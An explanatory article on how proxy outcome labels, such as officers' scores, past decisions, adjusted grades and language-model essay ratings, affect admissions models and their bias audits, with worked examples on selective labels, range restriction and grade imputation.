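# Proxy outcome labels in admissions models and their effect on bias audits

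## What is a proxy label, and why do admissions models need one?

An admissions model is a program that predicts a score for an application. Developers build it from past applications, each paired with a record of how the applicant fared, such as a reader's rating, an admit-or-reject decision, or a first-year grade. That record is the label, and the model learns patterns that connect applications to labels. A bias audit checks whether the model treats groups of applicants, such as men and women, differently. Many audits also use the same labels to decide which applicants were qualified. An error in the labels can therefore distort both the model and the audit, and the auditor may miss it because the model's scores are being compared with labels that contain the same error.

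### From the file to the label

*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) uses 1,112 real applications to a large master's program in public policy. Each application includes basic demographic facts, test scores, a résumé, transcripts from every earlier university, three letters of recommendation, and short essays on the applicant's background, reasons for applying and plans. Admissions officers followed a structured process to score each application from 4 to 20. Most applicants scored between 10 and 17, and the scores determined who got in.

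The model's inputs, or features, have to be numbers, so Isley and colleagues turned the documents into text embeddings. A text embedding is a list of numbers that a language model produces to represent a document. They kept 250 numbers for each of the four kinds of document and added some of the structured data, for a total of roughly 1,000 numbers per applicant. They left out gender and other explicit demographic fields because a college probably could not lawfully use them in a working model. They used the officers' score as the label.

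The program presumably wants to know how good an applicant is, but that appears nowhere in the data. The true label, Y, is the evaluation or outcome the institution wants to predict, whether or not anyone has recorded it. The proxy label, Y', is the recorded, adjusted or substituted value that stands in for Y when someone trains or audits a model.

Whether a number is the outcome of interest (Y) or a proxy for it (Y') depends on the institution's purpose. If the program only wants to reproduce its admissions officers' judgment, say to save them time, then the officers' score is Y and there is no proxy. If it wants people who will do well in the course, or later in government, the same score is Y'. The spreadsheet doesn't show which case applies, and staff at a college that has never discussed the question may well disagree about it.

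In their experiment, Isley and colleagues treated the officers' scores as the true outcome, Y, while granting that those scores may contain noise or bias of their own. They then made an artificial proxy, Y', by adding errors of a known size. Researchers call for this kind of injected bias because it lets them compare the flawed labels with labels stipulated to be true and see what the error does, whereas a real college usually has only the flawed labels.

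### Random error and label bias

Random error raises some applicants' labels and lowers others' with no pattern. Label bias is error that varies systematically between groups or with applicants' features. For example, suppose two men and two women all have a true score of 14, where G is the group each belongs to.

- Random error: the men's recorded scores are 15 and 13, the women's 13 and 15. Both groups average 14, as they should.
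- Label bias: the men's recorded scores are 16 and 14, the women's 14 and 12. The men now average 15 and the women 13.

The formula that Isley and colleagues used produces both kinds. For each applicant they drew a random number Z from a bell curve with mean b and standard deviation 1, then added it for men and subtracted it for women:

Y' = Y + Z if G is male

Y' = Y − Z if G is female

When b is 0, the only error is random. When b is 1, men gain a point on average and women lose one, as in the example above, so the gap between the groups widens by 2b, or two points. At the experiment's maximum b of 2.5, the gap widens by five points. This bias is deliberately very large, given that most applicants are within seven points of each other.

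Purely random errors in the labels tend to cancel out over thousands of files, so a model can still find the underlying pattern. More data does little to correct a systematic error, such as a two-point bias against women, which would be the same size after a million files.

Real label errors can affect groups unequally even when the bias isn't about group membership. An officer who overrates polished prose will raise the scores of everyone who paid for an essay coach, man or woman, which creates a gap if one group can afford coaches more often. Groups can also differ in how noisy their labels are. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) discusses a firm that uses performance reviews as its label, and cites evidence that reviews underrate some demographic groups and also measure those people's actual quality less reliably. The lower reliability is a problem even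 without the downward skew. Suppose the two men above get recorded scores of 14 and 14 while the women get 12 and 16. The averages are equal, but if "qualified" means 15 or more, one woman qualifies and neither man does. This is also label bias, because the pattern of error differs by group.

### Why nobody has the true score

The most basic reason admissions models need a proxy label is that quality has no agreed measure. Fawkes and colleagues describe "employee quality" as multifaceted and socially constructed, so the firm in their example predicts performance reviews, which are available. Similarly, an admissions office may care about grades, contributions to seminars and careers in public service, which will not rank applicants in the same order.

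A concrete label, such as the first-year grade, is easier to check than an admissions officer's impression, but it can still be a bad choice. Isley and colleagues describe a medical algorithm that predicted future health spending as a stand-in for future need. Spending was concrete and well recorded, but White patients, on average, spend more than equally sick Black patients, so the label understated how much care Black patients needed.

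Even when everyone agrees on the outcome, a college sees it only for the students who enrolled. Julia Stoyanovich, who directs New York University's Center for Responsible AI, says in NYU Tandon's *Should colleges use AI in admissions?*: "We don't know how somebody would have done who you didn't admit." Enrolled students' grades also partly reflect what the college did after admission. Fawkes and colleagues give the example of a bank whose interest rate on a loan affects whether the borrower repays it. Tutoring and financial aid plausibly affect first-year grades in a similar way, and if one group gets less of either, its grades will make its applicants look weaker than they were.

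Finally, a planned evaluation sometimes doesn't happen, as when England cancelled its school exams in 2020, or it happens and nobody keeps the result. If an admissions office keeps only its decisions and discards its officers' scores, an applicant who scored 17 and one who scored 14 may both appear as "admit", even though the second applicant's admission may have depended on how many places there were that year.

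Proxy labels are also common outside admissions. Fawkes and colleagues reviewed the benchmark datasets commonly used to study fairness in machine learning, keeping those tied to a concrete decision, including university admissions. They found a proxy-label problem in 69% of these datasets and a selection problem in 85%, meaning that people or outcomes were missing because of how the sample was chosen. Every dataset had at least one of the measurement problems they were looking for.

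### Two ways to audit a model

The more common kind of audit compares groups. The auditor identifies the applicants the model would admit, uses the label to sort all applicants into "qualified" and "unqualified" (with a cutoff if the label is a score), and calculates a few rates for each group. A group gap is the difference between two groups in one of these rates. The table uses an invented model and 100 applicants of each gender. The label marks 40 of the women and 50 of the men as qualified.

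| Rate | What it measures | Women | Men | Needs a label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Share of a group's applicants whom the model would admit | 30 of 100 (30%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | No |
| True positive rate | Among applicants labelled qualified, the share whom the model admits | 24 of 40 (60%) | 30 of 50 (60%) | Yes |
| False positive rate | Among applicants labelled unqualified, the share whom the model admits | 6 of 60 (10%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | Yes |
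| Positive predictive value | Among applicants whom the model admits, the share labelled qualified | 24 of 30 (80%) | 30 of 40 (75%) | Yes |

This model has a ten-point gap in favour of men in selection rate but no gap in true positive rate, so a college could truthfully report that it selects women and men labelled qualified at the same rate. That defence depends on the label being accurate. If ten of the rejected women were in fact qualified and the officers had underrated them, the true positive rate for women would be 24 of 50, or 48%, and the gap would be twelve points. Fawkes and colleagues warn that a model can seem to pass a fairness test in this way because the test relies on a biased outcome.

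Selection rates can be calculated without a label, because they only require counting admissions. Among the measures that Fawkes and colleagues tested, equality of selection rates was the most robust to errors in the data, and measures akin to positive predictive value were the least robust. But the model learned from labels, so a biased label can still cause a gap in selection rates. The gap alone also doesn't show whether the groups differed in their qualifications, which is usually the point in dispute.

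A correspondence audit instead alters only the signals of group membership in an application and measures how the score changes. The method comes from research on human decision-makers. Isley and colleagues recount one of the first such studies, in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers job applications that were identical except for the name. Applications from "Lakisha" or "Jamal" received significantly fewer callbacks than those from "Emily" or "Greg".

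For a model, the auditor makes a male-presenting and a female-presenting version of each file, scores both, and averages the difference:

bias = average of (score of the male version − score of the female version)

If the male versions average 14.2 and the female versions 13.7, the bias is half a point in favour of men. Applications reveal gender in many places besides the name, so Isley and colleagues also used language models to alter pronouns, titles such as "Mr.", family words such as "daughter", and occupations and organisations that reveal gender, such as "waitress" or a fraternity. They drew each new name from past applicants from the same country, because home countries are prominent in the applications and a mismatched name would have changed more than gender.

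This audit also needs no label, which helps when the labels are in doubt. But it tests only the signals that the auditor swaps. If a model undervalues public service in a year when more women than men have done it, each woman's file would still list the same service after the swap. Both versions would lose the same points, and the audit could find no bias. The auditor also doesn't learn whether either score was right.

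### How colleges use AI now

Colleges now use such tools, though it is hard to tell how much. An Associated Press story in Fortune (2025) reported that colleges were starting to use AI tools to screen and analyze applications, and that not all colleges were eager to discuss it. Bloomberg Government's *Colleges Are Letting AI Bots Help Make Decisions on Who to Admit* (2026) reported that admissions departments across the United States were turning to AI for help with essays and transcripts, and named Virginia Tech and the California Institute of Technology. Some colleges state publicly that AI only supplements human review. According to a letter of 7 September 2026 from the chairman of the House Committee on Education and Workforce, other reports suggest that some colleges use AI, or are considering using it, for final decisions.

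Colleges' use of AI in admissions gets little oversight. *With little oversight, colleges are using AI to handle admissions work* (Carapezza, 2026) raises concerns about privacy, transparency and equity, and *Student Protections Haven't Kept Up With Higher Ed's Adoption of AI* (Sanchez, 2026) covers a report by the group Student Defense that lists bias among the risks. The US Justice Department investigates admissions for discrimination, and its former civil rights chief, Harmeet Dhillon, said in November that staff were exploring AI to analyse the data universities submit (The Harvard Crimson, *Former DOJ Civil Rights Chief Says Division Exploring AI Use*, 2026). But this work examines whom colleges admit, not their software. In Europe, the AI Act treats systems that evaluate applicants for admission as high-risk (European Commission, *Education and vocational training*), but the duties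 on such systems apply only from 2 December 2027 (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026).

In its letter, the House committee asks the Government Accountability Office, which carries out audits for Congress, to find out how widespread these uses are and how colleges make sure that AI outputs "are accurate and treat applicants impartially". Some of the tools may never have been trained on a college's own records; a general-purpose language model can summarise a transcript without them. But a college that wants to show that its tool scores applicants accurately has to compare the scores with a label, and in most admissions offices the available label will be a proxy.

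## What can stand in for a missing evaluation score?

An admissions office that never collected its officers' scores, or threw them away, usually still has its decisions, the grades of the students who enrolled, and the applications. Researchers can get a substitute label from any of these. They can use the decisions unchanged, but grades usually need some correction for the courses each student took. They can also rate the old applications, using either a statistical model of how officers score or a language model whose ratings they have tuned to match officers' ratings.

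### Past decisions

Past admissions decisions are the easiest label to obtain, and they exist for every applicant, including those the college rejected. They also reflect the committee's preferences at the time, whether or not those preferences were justified.

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, began writing a program to copy the school's initial screening decisions. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the school rejected three-quarters of its 2,500 annual applicants on the written form alone, and Franglen read some of the forms himself. He studied how he and his colleagues chose, wrote rules to imitate them, and adjusted the rules until the program's scores closely matched the selection panel's gradings. He used no machine learning, but the gradings served the same purpose as training labels do now. By 1982 the program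 was doing all of the initial screening.

The Commission for Racial Equality found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination after two senior lecturers reported the program to it in December 1986. The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Applicants could lose 15 points for a non-European name, and women lost three points on average, according to IEEE Spectrum. *A blot on the profession*, a British Medical Journal editorial on the case (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), reports that up to 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have been refused an interview because of their sex or origin.

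The school had tested the program and found an excellent correlation of 90–95% with the panel's gradings, but the panel had been marking down the same people. Lowry and Macpherson stressed that the program only reproduced existing bias and added none. Removing the deductions would probably have lowered the correlation, so a fairer program would have done worse on the test. Comparing the school with others would not have revealed the problem either, since 12% of St George's students had non-European names, against 5% at Westminster Medical School.

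The computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin began doing something similar with machine learning in 2013. *GRADE* (Waters and Miikkulainen, 2013) describes a system trained on 1,467 PhD applications from the previous four years, each labelled with the committee's decision. The system estimated a new applicant's chance of admission and converted it to a score out of 5, like the scores faculty reviewers gave. In 2013 the committee admitted 92 of 588 applicants, and the system predicted 87.1% of the decisions correctly, but a program that rejected everyone would have been right 84.4% of the time. The system was more useful for spotting clear rejections. It could identify about half of the rejected applicants with almost no mistakes, and 362 files got only a quick check instead of a full review.

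The committee's decisions reflected both applicants' quality and the department's consideration of how many new students each research area wanted. GRADE learned to give lower chances to applicants in machine learning and robotics, where well-qualified candidates were plentiful. Someone rejected in a crowded area could easily have been stronger than someone admitted in a less popular one, so the label understates the quality of applicants in popular fields. If men and women apply to different fields, this error can create a gap between them in the label.

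GRADE also used past decisions as an input. For each applicant's previous university, it calculated a score from the committee's record with that university. Leaving aside a correction for universities with few applicants, the formula was:

university score = log(number admitted ÷ number rejected)

A university with six past applicants admitted and four rejected would score about 0.4, and a university with one admitted and nine rejected would score about −2.2. This score was one of the most heavily weighted features in the model. If earlier committees had underrated a university, their decisions would count against a new applicant from there twice, through the labels and through the score.

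When Waters and Miikkulainen included applicants' gender, ethnicity and national origin as features, all three received zero weight in the model. This doesn't establish their conclusion that the department based its decisions on academic merit. GRADE's training method penalises non-zero weights, and the final model kept only 58 of its 427 features. A feature drops out when it adds little to the others, which can happen because the committee was neutral or because other features already carry the same information. Critics made this point to Inside Higher Ed, arguing that the system might undervalue women's colleges and historically Black universities. Manish Raghavan, who studied algorithmic bias at Cornell, told the outlet he was surprised that there appeared to have been no effort to audit GRADE's effects on different groups.

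Retraining might not have helped. Waters and Miikkulainen expected the training data to grow each year as the committee made new decisions, but reviewers now saw GRADE's score before deciding, so later labels would have partly reflected those scores. The university stopped using the system in 2020. The department cited "the potential to encode bias" in a statement reproduced in the AI Incident Database, while a Graduate School spokesperson told Inside Higher Ed that the system had become too difficult to maintain.

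Researchers still train models on decisions. Van Busum and Fang (2024), in *Bias Analysis of AI Models for Undergraduate Student Admissions*, used about 19,500 applications to the School of Science at a large urban American university. Their label recorded whether the school admitted a student directly, so it grouped students admitted to the university but not the school with students the university rejected. The models reproduced 88% of decisions from the years when the university required test scores, and 89% from the test-optional years. Accuracy fell to 80% when all the years were pooled and test scores were left out, probably because many of the pooled decisions had depended on those scores.

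Van Busum and Fang then compared the models' error rates between groups, counting any prediction that differed from the college's decision as an error and any gap of more than five percentage points as bias. All three models wrongly admitted white applicants more often than non-white applicants, and two of the three wrongly rejected non-white applicants more often. The results are good evidence that the models reproduced the college's decisions less accurately for some groups, but they don't show whether the college had treated those groups fairly. Van Busum and Fang acknowledge that they were looking for bias in the models, not evaluating the admissions policy.

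A model trained on decisions can also be unstable for individual applicants. Lee, Harvey and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithms for College Admissions Decision Support*, trained ranking models on four years of data from a selective American college, then retrained them on random resamples of the same data. At most 9% of applicants were consistently in the top 20%, compared with 20% if the rankings had been perfectly stable. A college that replaced missing scores with such a model's scores would give many applicants a label that depended on which records happened to be sampled for training.

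People outside a college often can't get its admissions decisions. *A Hybrid Machine Learning Approach for Graduate Admission Prediction* (Heidari Fard and Tabrizi, 2026) instead used 13,000 results that applicants reported on the website GradCafe. This adds another problem, because the data cover only people who chose to post, and those with good news may be more likely to share it.

### Grades adjusted for the course

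Grades earned after enrolment are closer to what many colleges want to predict, and they don't depend on an admissions officer's opinion. But they exist only for students who enrolled, and a grade average also depends on which courses a student chose. A student who takes hard courses can have a lower average than a weaker student who takes easy ones.

The usual correction treats each grade as the sum of a student's ability and a course's difficulty. *The Course Difficulty Analysis Cookbook* (2025) describes several versions, of which the additive grade point model is the simplest:

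grade = student's ability − course's difficulty + random error

A regression estimates all the student abilities and course difficulties together. This works because some students take more than one course, and their grades show how the courses compare. In this invented example, Chen is the only student who took both courses.

| Student | Statistics | Policy seminar | Raw average | Adjusted to the seminar's scale |
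|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3.3 | – | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Ben | – | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Chen | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |

Chen's grade was 0.6 lower in statistics, so the model estimates that statistics is 0.6 points harder and raises Ana's 3.3 to 3.9, which moves her from below Ben to above him. Real data would have thousands of students in Chen's position, so one person's bad term would affect the estimates much less. Item response models, borrowed from the analysis of exam questions, use the same comparison of ability with difficulty to predict the probability of a result instead of the grade.

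The adjustments can be large. *A Regression Approach to Fairer Grading* (2012) estimated that differences in grading policy between some courses could move a student's grade half a letter away from their "true" aptitude. In a program where most students get a B+ or an A−, half a letter would reorder much of the class.

Course choice also affects how useful admissions tests appear to be. In *Individual Differences in Course Choice*, Berry and Sackett (2009) used more than five million grades from 167,816 students to measure how much of the variation in college performance SAT scores and high-school grades could explain. To account for course choice, they predicted students' grades in individual courses instead of their overall averages. The share of variance explained was 30 to 40% lower when they used the averages, even though the students and their test scores were the same. For example,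 if the predictors explained 30% of the variation in course grades, they would explain only about 18 to 21% of the variation in averages. A college that used the raw average as its label would conclude that its admissions criteria were much weaker than they were.

This would be expected if better-prepared students tend to choose harder courses, since their averages then understate their ability. The adjusted label can understate the ability of specialists, because the additive model assumes that a student is equally able in every subject. If gifted linguists fill an advanced Arabic course and get better grades there than elsewhere, the model will treat their high grades as a sign of lenient grading and lower their adjusted labels. If one group of students specialises more than another, the correction itself could introduce label bias.

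Applying the same idea to high-school transcripts is at an early stage. Russell (2025), in *NEPC Review*, assessed an item response measure of transcript strength that accounts for course selection and judged that it needed more research before admissions officers could use it.

A college can avoid much of the adjustment by using only grades from courses that every student must take. In *Reassessing the Role of Standardized Tests in University Admissions*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) did this with 13,092 applications to a public policy master's program to study how much scores on the GRE, a graduate admissions test, improve the choice of students. Their main label was the average grade in the required first-semester statistics and economics courses, which had fairly stable curricula and a fixed grading curve. They also tried several other grade labels, each with its own gaps.

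| Grade label | How they built it | What it misses or distorts |
|---|---|---|
| First-semester quantitative average | Grades in required statistics and economics | 92% of students took at least one of the courses, but only 76% took both |
| First-year quantitative average | Adds the second semester's required courses | Only 62% took the full set, and most courses had no letter grades in spring 2020 |
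| Overall average | All letter-graded courses, weighted by credits | Includes electives, so course choice matters again |
| Course passage | B or better in every first-year quantitative course, at the first attempt | Ignores all differences above a B and counts withdrawals as failures |

The missing courses matter because students could skip one by passing a placement test or, for some courses, by showing that they had already covered the material. These students would probably have done well in the course they skipped, so, as Gaebler and colleagues point out, their averages may understate their ability. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis without students who had taken only one of the two courses. This removes the distorted averages, but also many of the best-prepared students. The main findings about the GRE held up under all of these labels, but a comparison of men and women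 might not be as stable.

Even the cleanest of these labels is rather coarse. Grades below B− were so rare that Gaebler and colleagues merged them with B−, and most students got a B+ or A− in both courses. Only 2,159 of the applicants had enrolled, so the researchers had to use predicted grades for everyone else.

### A composite of modelled ratings

Grades are also a poor measure of leadership and public service, which the program valued. Gaebler and colleagues therefore built a second kind of label, a holistic score that imitates the program's rubric, which covers academics, leadership, service and receptiveness. The program's expert readers had rated applicants in these areas from 1 to 5. The researchers took those ratings from the most recent admissions round, but they needed scores for applicants going back to 2013, which they produced in four steps.

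1. They fitted a separate linear model for leadership, service and receptiveness, to predict the readers' ratings from relevant facts in the letters, résumés and essays. The service model, for example, used public service experience.
2. They applied the three models to the older applications, which gave each applicant a predicted rating in each area.
3. For academics, they predicted each applicant's first-year quantitative grades and rescaled the predictions to have the same mean and variance as the readers' academic ratings.
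4. They added up the four ratings, using the program's own weights.

The rescaling in step 3 keeps applicants in the same order and changes only the units:

academic rating = readers' mean + readers' spread × (predicted grade − mean predicted grade) ÷ spread of predicted grades

Suppose predicted grades have a mean of 3.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and readers' academic ratings have a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8. An applicant with a predicted grade of 3.6 is one standard deviation above the mean, so they get an academic rating one standard deviation above the mean rating, which is 4.3. If the models predict 3.5 for leadership, 4.0 for service and 3.2 for receptiveness, and the four areas count equally, the total is 15.0. The main text gives the possible range of totals as 4 to 20, but the appendix gives it as 0 to 20. Four ratings of at least 1, with weights that add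 up to four, give a minimum of 4.

This label covers every applicant, whether or not the college admitted them, and it includes qualities that grades don't capture. Its academic part is only as good as the predicted grades. The other three parts reflect what readers usually reward, as far as a linear model can capture it. If an applicant showed leadership in an unusual way that a reader would have recognised but the extracted facts don't describe, the applicant will get an ordinary rating. If readers systematically underrated one group's service, and the model can reproduce that pattern from the facts in the file, it will also underrate the service of that group's applicants from ten years earlier.

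Differences in academics may also affect the final ranking more than the program's official weights imply. Predictions from a linear model usually vary less than the ratings they imitate, because they leave out the variation the model can't explain. Gaebler and colleagues describe stretching the academic predictions to match the spread of the readers' ratings, but they mention no such step for the other three areas.

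Gaebler and colleagues used the score to evaluate a simulated policy of admitting the applicants their models ranked highest. The simulated classes averaged 15.7 when the models used GRE scores and 15.5 when they did not, while the applicants the program actually admitted averaged 14.9. The researchers conclude that the algorithmic policy substantially outperformed the officers, even without test scores. They may be right, but the comparison favours the algorithm because, for three of the four areas, the same modelled ratings helped both to select the simulated class and to grade it. An officer who admitted someone for a good reason that the models missed would get no credit. The small difference between 15.7 and 15.5 is easier to trust because both simulated policies had the same advantage.

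### Essay ratings by a language model

A language model can also rate the documents directly. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) needed a quality score for the essays in 7,462 applications to a public policy master's program, far more than admissions officers could reasonably reread. They had a language model rate each essay from 1 to 5 on seven dimensions: grammar, style, clarity, response to the prompt, voice, commitment to public service, and demonstrated leadership. The instructions were as concrete as possible. For example, an essay earned a 5 for grammar if it had at most one surface error, and a 1 if it had eleven or more, or several errors that blocked the meaning.

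The language model's ratings alone don't say how much each dimension matters to the program. To find out, the researchers asked five admissions officers to compare 100 essays with a typical submission, on a six-point scale from "much weaker" to "much stronger". Four officers rated all 100 and one rated 60, for a total of 460 ratings. The researchers then fitted this regression:

officer's rating = officer's usual level + w₁ × grammar + w₂ × style + … + w₇ × leadership + error

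The first term accounts for some officers being more generous than others. The weights, w₁ to w₇, show how much an extra point on each dimension tends to raise an officer's rating. With these weights, the researchers could calculate a score for any essay without asking an officer.

The resulting scores had a correlation of 0.70 with the officers' average ratings, which means the two share about half of their variation (0.70 squared). That is respectable for something as subjective as essay quality, but the researchers seem to have measured the correlation on the same essays they used to set the weights, which would make it somewhat too high. All 100 essays answered a single prompt, in 2023 or 2024, but the researchers then applied the score to other essays and to years as far back as 2020. Isley and colleagues caution that the score may systematically miss qualities that matter in admissions.

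The essay score covers everyone who submitted an essay, a great advantage over grades. Its most likely error is crediting applicants for help from their writing tools. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, essay scores rose sharply, mostly because of better grammar, style and clarity, and the gains were largest for international applicants. In the 2025 cycle, a commercial detector classified at least one essay as AI-written for 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic applicants. If the true label is the applicant's own writing ability, the score now overstates it for many applicants, and more often for international ones.

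The officers' ratings have a different problem, because they were linked to whether the officers suspected AI use. Isley and colleagues also asked the officers how likely each essay was to be AI-written, again on a six-point scale. Essays that the officers considered "very likely AI" got markedly lower quality ratings. Each step towards "very likely AI" went with a quality rating about 0.11 points lower, even after the researchers adjusted for the language model's quality scores, the detector's verdict and the applicant's background. The detector's verdict made no clear difference to the ratings once they had accounted for the officers' suspicion.

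When officers suspected AI, the detector agreed only 67.8% of the time, so some people who wrote their own essays probably lost marks too. The evidence isn't conclusive, since qualities that the seven dimensions miss may have made officers both dislike certain essays and suspect AI. But admissions decisions also suggest a penalty. In the 2023 and 2024 cycles, each AI-written essay was associated with a 1.5-percentage-point lower chance of admission among otherwise similar applicants.

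The expert label can drift even if the officers and the rubric stay the same. Before ChatGPT, an officer had little reason to wonder whether a machine wrote a fluent essay. By 2024, an officer could be suspicious of the same essay, so equal ratings from 2021 and 2024 may not mean the same thing. A model trained on both years would learn a mix of the two standards. Because international applicants use AI more, the change in standards could affect them more, and an auditor might mistake that effect for a change in the quality of their applications.

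Isley and colleagues tried to keep this penalty out of their essay score by dropping the 22 ratings where an officer had answered "very likely AI", but they kept ratings affected by milder suspicion. Whether the penalty belongs in the label depends on what the program wants to measure. Its rules prohibited AI-written essays, so it could reasonably count a violation against an applicant, though it would then want a more accurate way to detect one than an officer's hunch. The program overhauled its admissions process after seeing the results, so its decisions from 2025 onwards may not be comparable with earlier ones.

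## What can be learned when only enrolled students have grades?

A college has grades only for the applicants it admitted who then enrolled, about one in six in the GRE study by Gaebler and colleagues. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because earlier decisions determine which labels exist. When developers test a model on the available data, they measure its error only for the people who were selected, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025).

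A model fitted to enrolled students may predict poorly for other applicants. If the college rarely admits people with low test scores, the model has to extrapolate to predict their grades. The few low scorers who did enrol are also unusual, since the college presumably admitted them for a reason that may not be in the data. Enrolment also distorts the sample, because some of the strongest applicants get better offers and go elsewhere. Groups that the college seldom admitted supply few of the grades, so the model's measured accuracy may be especially misleading for them, a concern that *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) raises.

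Missing grades can also make a bias audit useless. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a college admitted qualified men and women at the same rate, but uses only enrolled students because nobody else has grades. Everyone in the data was admitted, so the true positive rate is 100% for both groups. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that the gap will be zero however unfair the decisions were.

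### How an unrecorded quality distorts group comparisons

Suppose an admissions officer interviews applicants but keeps no record of the interviews. People who interview well also tend to get better grades, and the officer holds women to a higher standard than men. The causal path looks like this:

group → admission ← interview → grade

Men and women interview equally well among all applicants, but among those admitted the women interview better, because the officer turned away women who would have got in as men. Statisticians call admission a collider because gender and interview performance both affect it, and looking only at admitted people creates a link between the two.

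In this invented example, four women and four men have identical files and differ only in their interviews. Everyone the college admits enrols.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Grades the four applicants would earn | 3.0, 3.2, 3.4, 3.6 | 3.0, 3.2, 3.4, 3.6 |
| Average for all four | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Grades of those the college admits | 3.6 | 3.4, 3.6 |
| Average for those admitted | 3.6 | 3.5 |

A researcher who has only the files and the grades will find that women earn grades 0.1 points higher than men with the same file. Using this pattern to fill in the missing grades gives every rejected woman a 3.6 and every rejected man a 3.5. The estimated averages are then 3.6 for women and 3.5 for men, but the true average is 3.3 for both.

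Valdrighi and colleagues give a formula for this error. They derive it for yes-or-no labels, but the same arithmetic works for average grades:

measured gap = true gap + (women's rejection rate × women's imputation error) − (men's rejection rate × men's imputation error)

The rejected women would have averaged 3.2 and the rejected men 3.1, so the imputed grades are 0.4 too high for both. The true gap between all women and all men who applied is 0, but the college rejected 75% of the women and 50% of the men. Imputation therefore raises the women's overall average by 0.75 × 0.4, or 0.3, and the men's by 0.50 × 0.4, or 0.2, which produces a measured gap of 0.1. Imputation can thus create a gap between two groups even when it is equally inaccurate for the rejected applicants in both.

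The distortion is reversed when a college applies a lower standard to a group. *Do GRE scores help predict getting a physics Ph.D.?* (Weissman, 2019) criticised a study by Miller and colleagues that compared students in similarly ranked physics programs. The study's model gave underrepresented minorities a lower chance of finishing the degree than other students with the same grades and scores. Weissman suggested that this was at least partly an artefact. If departments try to admit more students from a group, its members in a given rank of program will on average have less of the other strengths that departments look for, such as research experience, and the model's estimate for the group will include the effect of that difference. Weissman couldn't test this because Miller and colleagues had not released the necessary data.

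### Correcting for range restriction

Selection also changes how useful an admissions test appears to be. Weissman calculates that if a college gives equal weight to two unrelated qualities and admits the top half of applicants, the two will have a correlation of −0.47 among those admitted. The correlation is negative because applicants who were weak in one quality had to be strong in the other to get in.

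In *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests*, Small (2017) simulated applicants whose later performance depended equally on a test score and on research experience. In one version, the college admitted 23% of them and gave the test score twice as much weight as experience. Among the admitted students, the score had no significant correlation with performance, because many high scorers had little experience. A researcher with only these students' records might conclude that the test was useless, even though it explained a quarter of the variation in performance among all applicants.

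Even without a second quality, a correlation usually shrinks when everyone in the data has similar scores, an effect called range restriction. Weissman cites a 1993 study of psychology students in which GRE scores correlated at 0.55 to 0.70 with performance in several courses. The program had not used the GRE to choose its students, so their scores varied widely. The correlations were much lower in a subset with a narrower range of scores.

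The standard correction, which R Documentation's *rangeCorrection* lists as Thorndike Case 2, is:

r_c = rU / √(1 − r² + r²U²)

Here r is the correlation among enrolled students, r_c is the estimated correlation among all applicants, and U is the standard deviation of test scores among all applicants divided by the standard deviation among enrolled students. Suppose r is 0.30, and the scores have a standard deviation of 9 points among applicants and 6 among enrolled students, so that U is 1.5:

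r_c = 0.45 / √(1 − 0.09 + 0.2025) ≈ 0.43

The share of variation in grades that the test explains (the correlation squared) doubles from 9% to 18%.

The correction is exact under three assumptions:

- Average grades rise in a straight line with test scores.
- Grades are equally scattered around that line at every score.
- The college selected students on the test score alone.

If a college selects on test scores alone and grades rise with scores in a straight line, selection changes the correlation between them but not the line, as the National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991) explains. But few colleges select on a test alone, and grades often level off near the top of the scale.

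Gross and Fleischman (1983), in *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated*, tested the correction when its assumptions fail. They took the test scores of 913 schoolchildren, for whom they knew the true correlations, and made six datasets that broke the first or second assumption. They then simulated selection by various rules and applied the correction. The errors were fairly small when 80% or 90% of the children were selected, but reached 37% when 70% were. In five datasets, the corrected figure was still closer to the truth than the uncorrected one. In the sixth, where the line grew steeper and the scatter narrower at high scores, the corrected figure was too high and usually further from the truth than the uncorrected one.

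The formula also doesn't give a consistent estimate of how much a test adds to what a college already knows from an applicant's grades, even when the college selects on the test alone (Rothstein, 2002, *Admissions Bias*). Rothstein (2004), in *College performance predictions and the SAT*, used a different method on University of California data and estimated that the SAT's contribution to predicting first-year grades was about 20% smaller than the usual methods implied.

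### Imputing the missing grades

To cover the whole applicant pool, Gaebler and colleagues filled in the missing grades instead of correcting a correlation. They used multiple imputation, which produces many plausible versions of the missing data:

1. They trained models on enrolled students to predict the probability of each grade, from B− or lower up to A, in the required statistics and economics courses. The models used everything available in the application, along with demographics.
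2. For each applicant without grades, they drew a grade in each course at random, using those probabilities, and averaged the two.
3. They refitted the models and drew new grades 200 times.
4. They ran the analysis on each version and combined the results, with confidence intervals that reflect how much the versions disagree.

If a model gives an applicant a 30% chance of an A− in statistics, the applicant gets an A− in about 60 of the 200 versions. Filling in each applicant's average predicted grade would be simpler, but it would make the missing grades look more predictable than real ones.

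The researchers then trained separate models to choose students, some that used GRE scores and some that didn't. Unlike the imputation models, these excluded gender, race and other demographics. They predicted grades for each year's applicants with a model trained on the other eight years, and "admitted" the 20% with the highest predicted grades.

The table shows results for three sets of information. In each pair of figures, the first is without GRE scores and the second is with them. R² is the squared correlation between predicted and actual grades, with imputed grades used where there were no actual ones.

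| Information besides the GRE | R², enrolled students only | R², all applicants | Average grade of the class | Gain from the GRE | Decisions that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier grades | 5%, 25% | 8%, 31% | 3.51, 3.62 | 0.108 | 20.1% |
| Plus strength of earlier university | 16%, 28% | 18%, 35% | 3.58, 3.63 | 0.051 | 13.4% |
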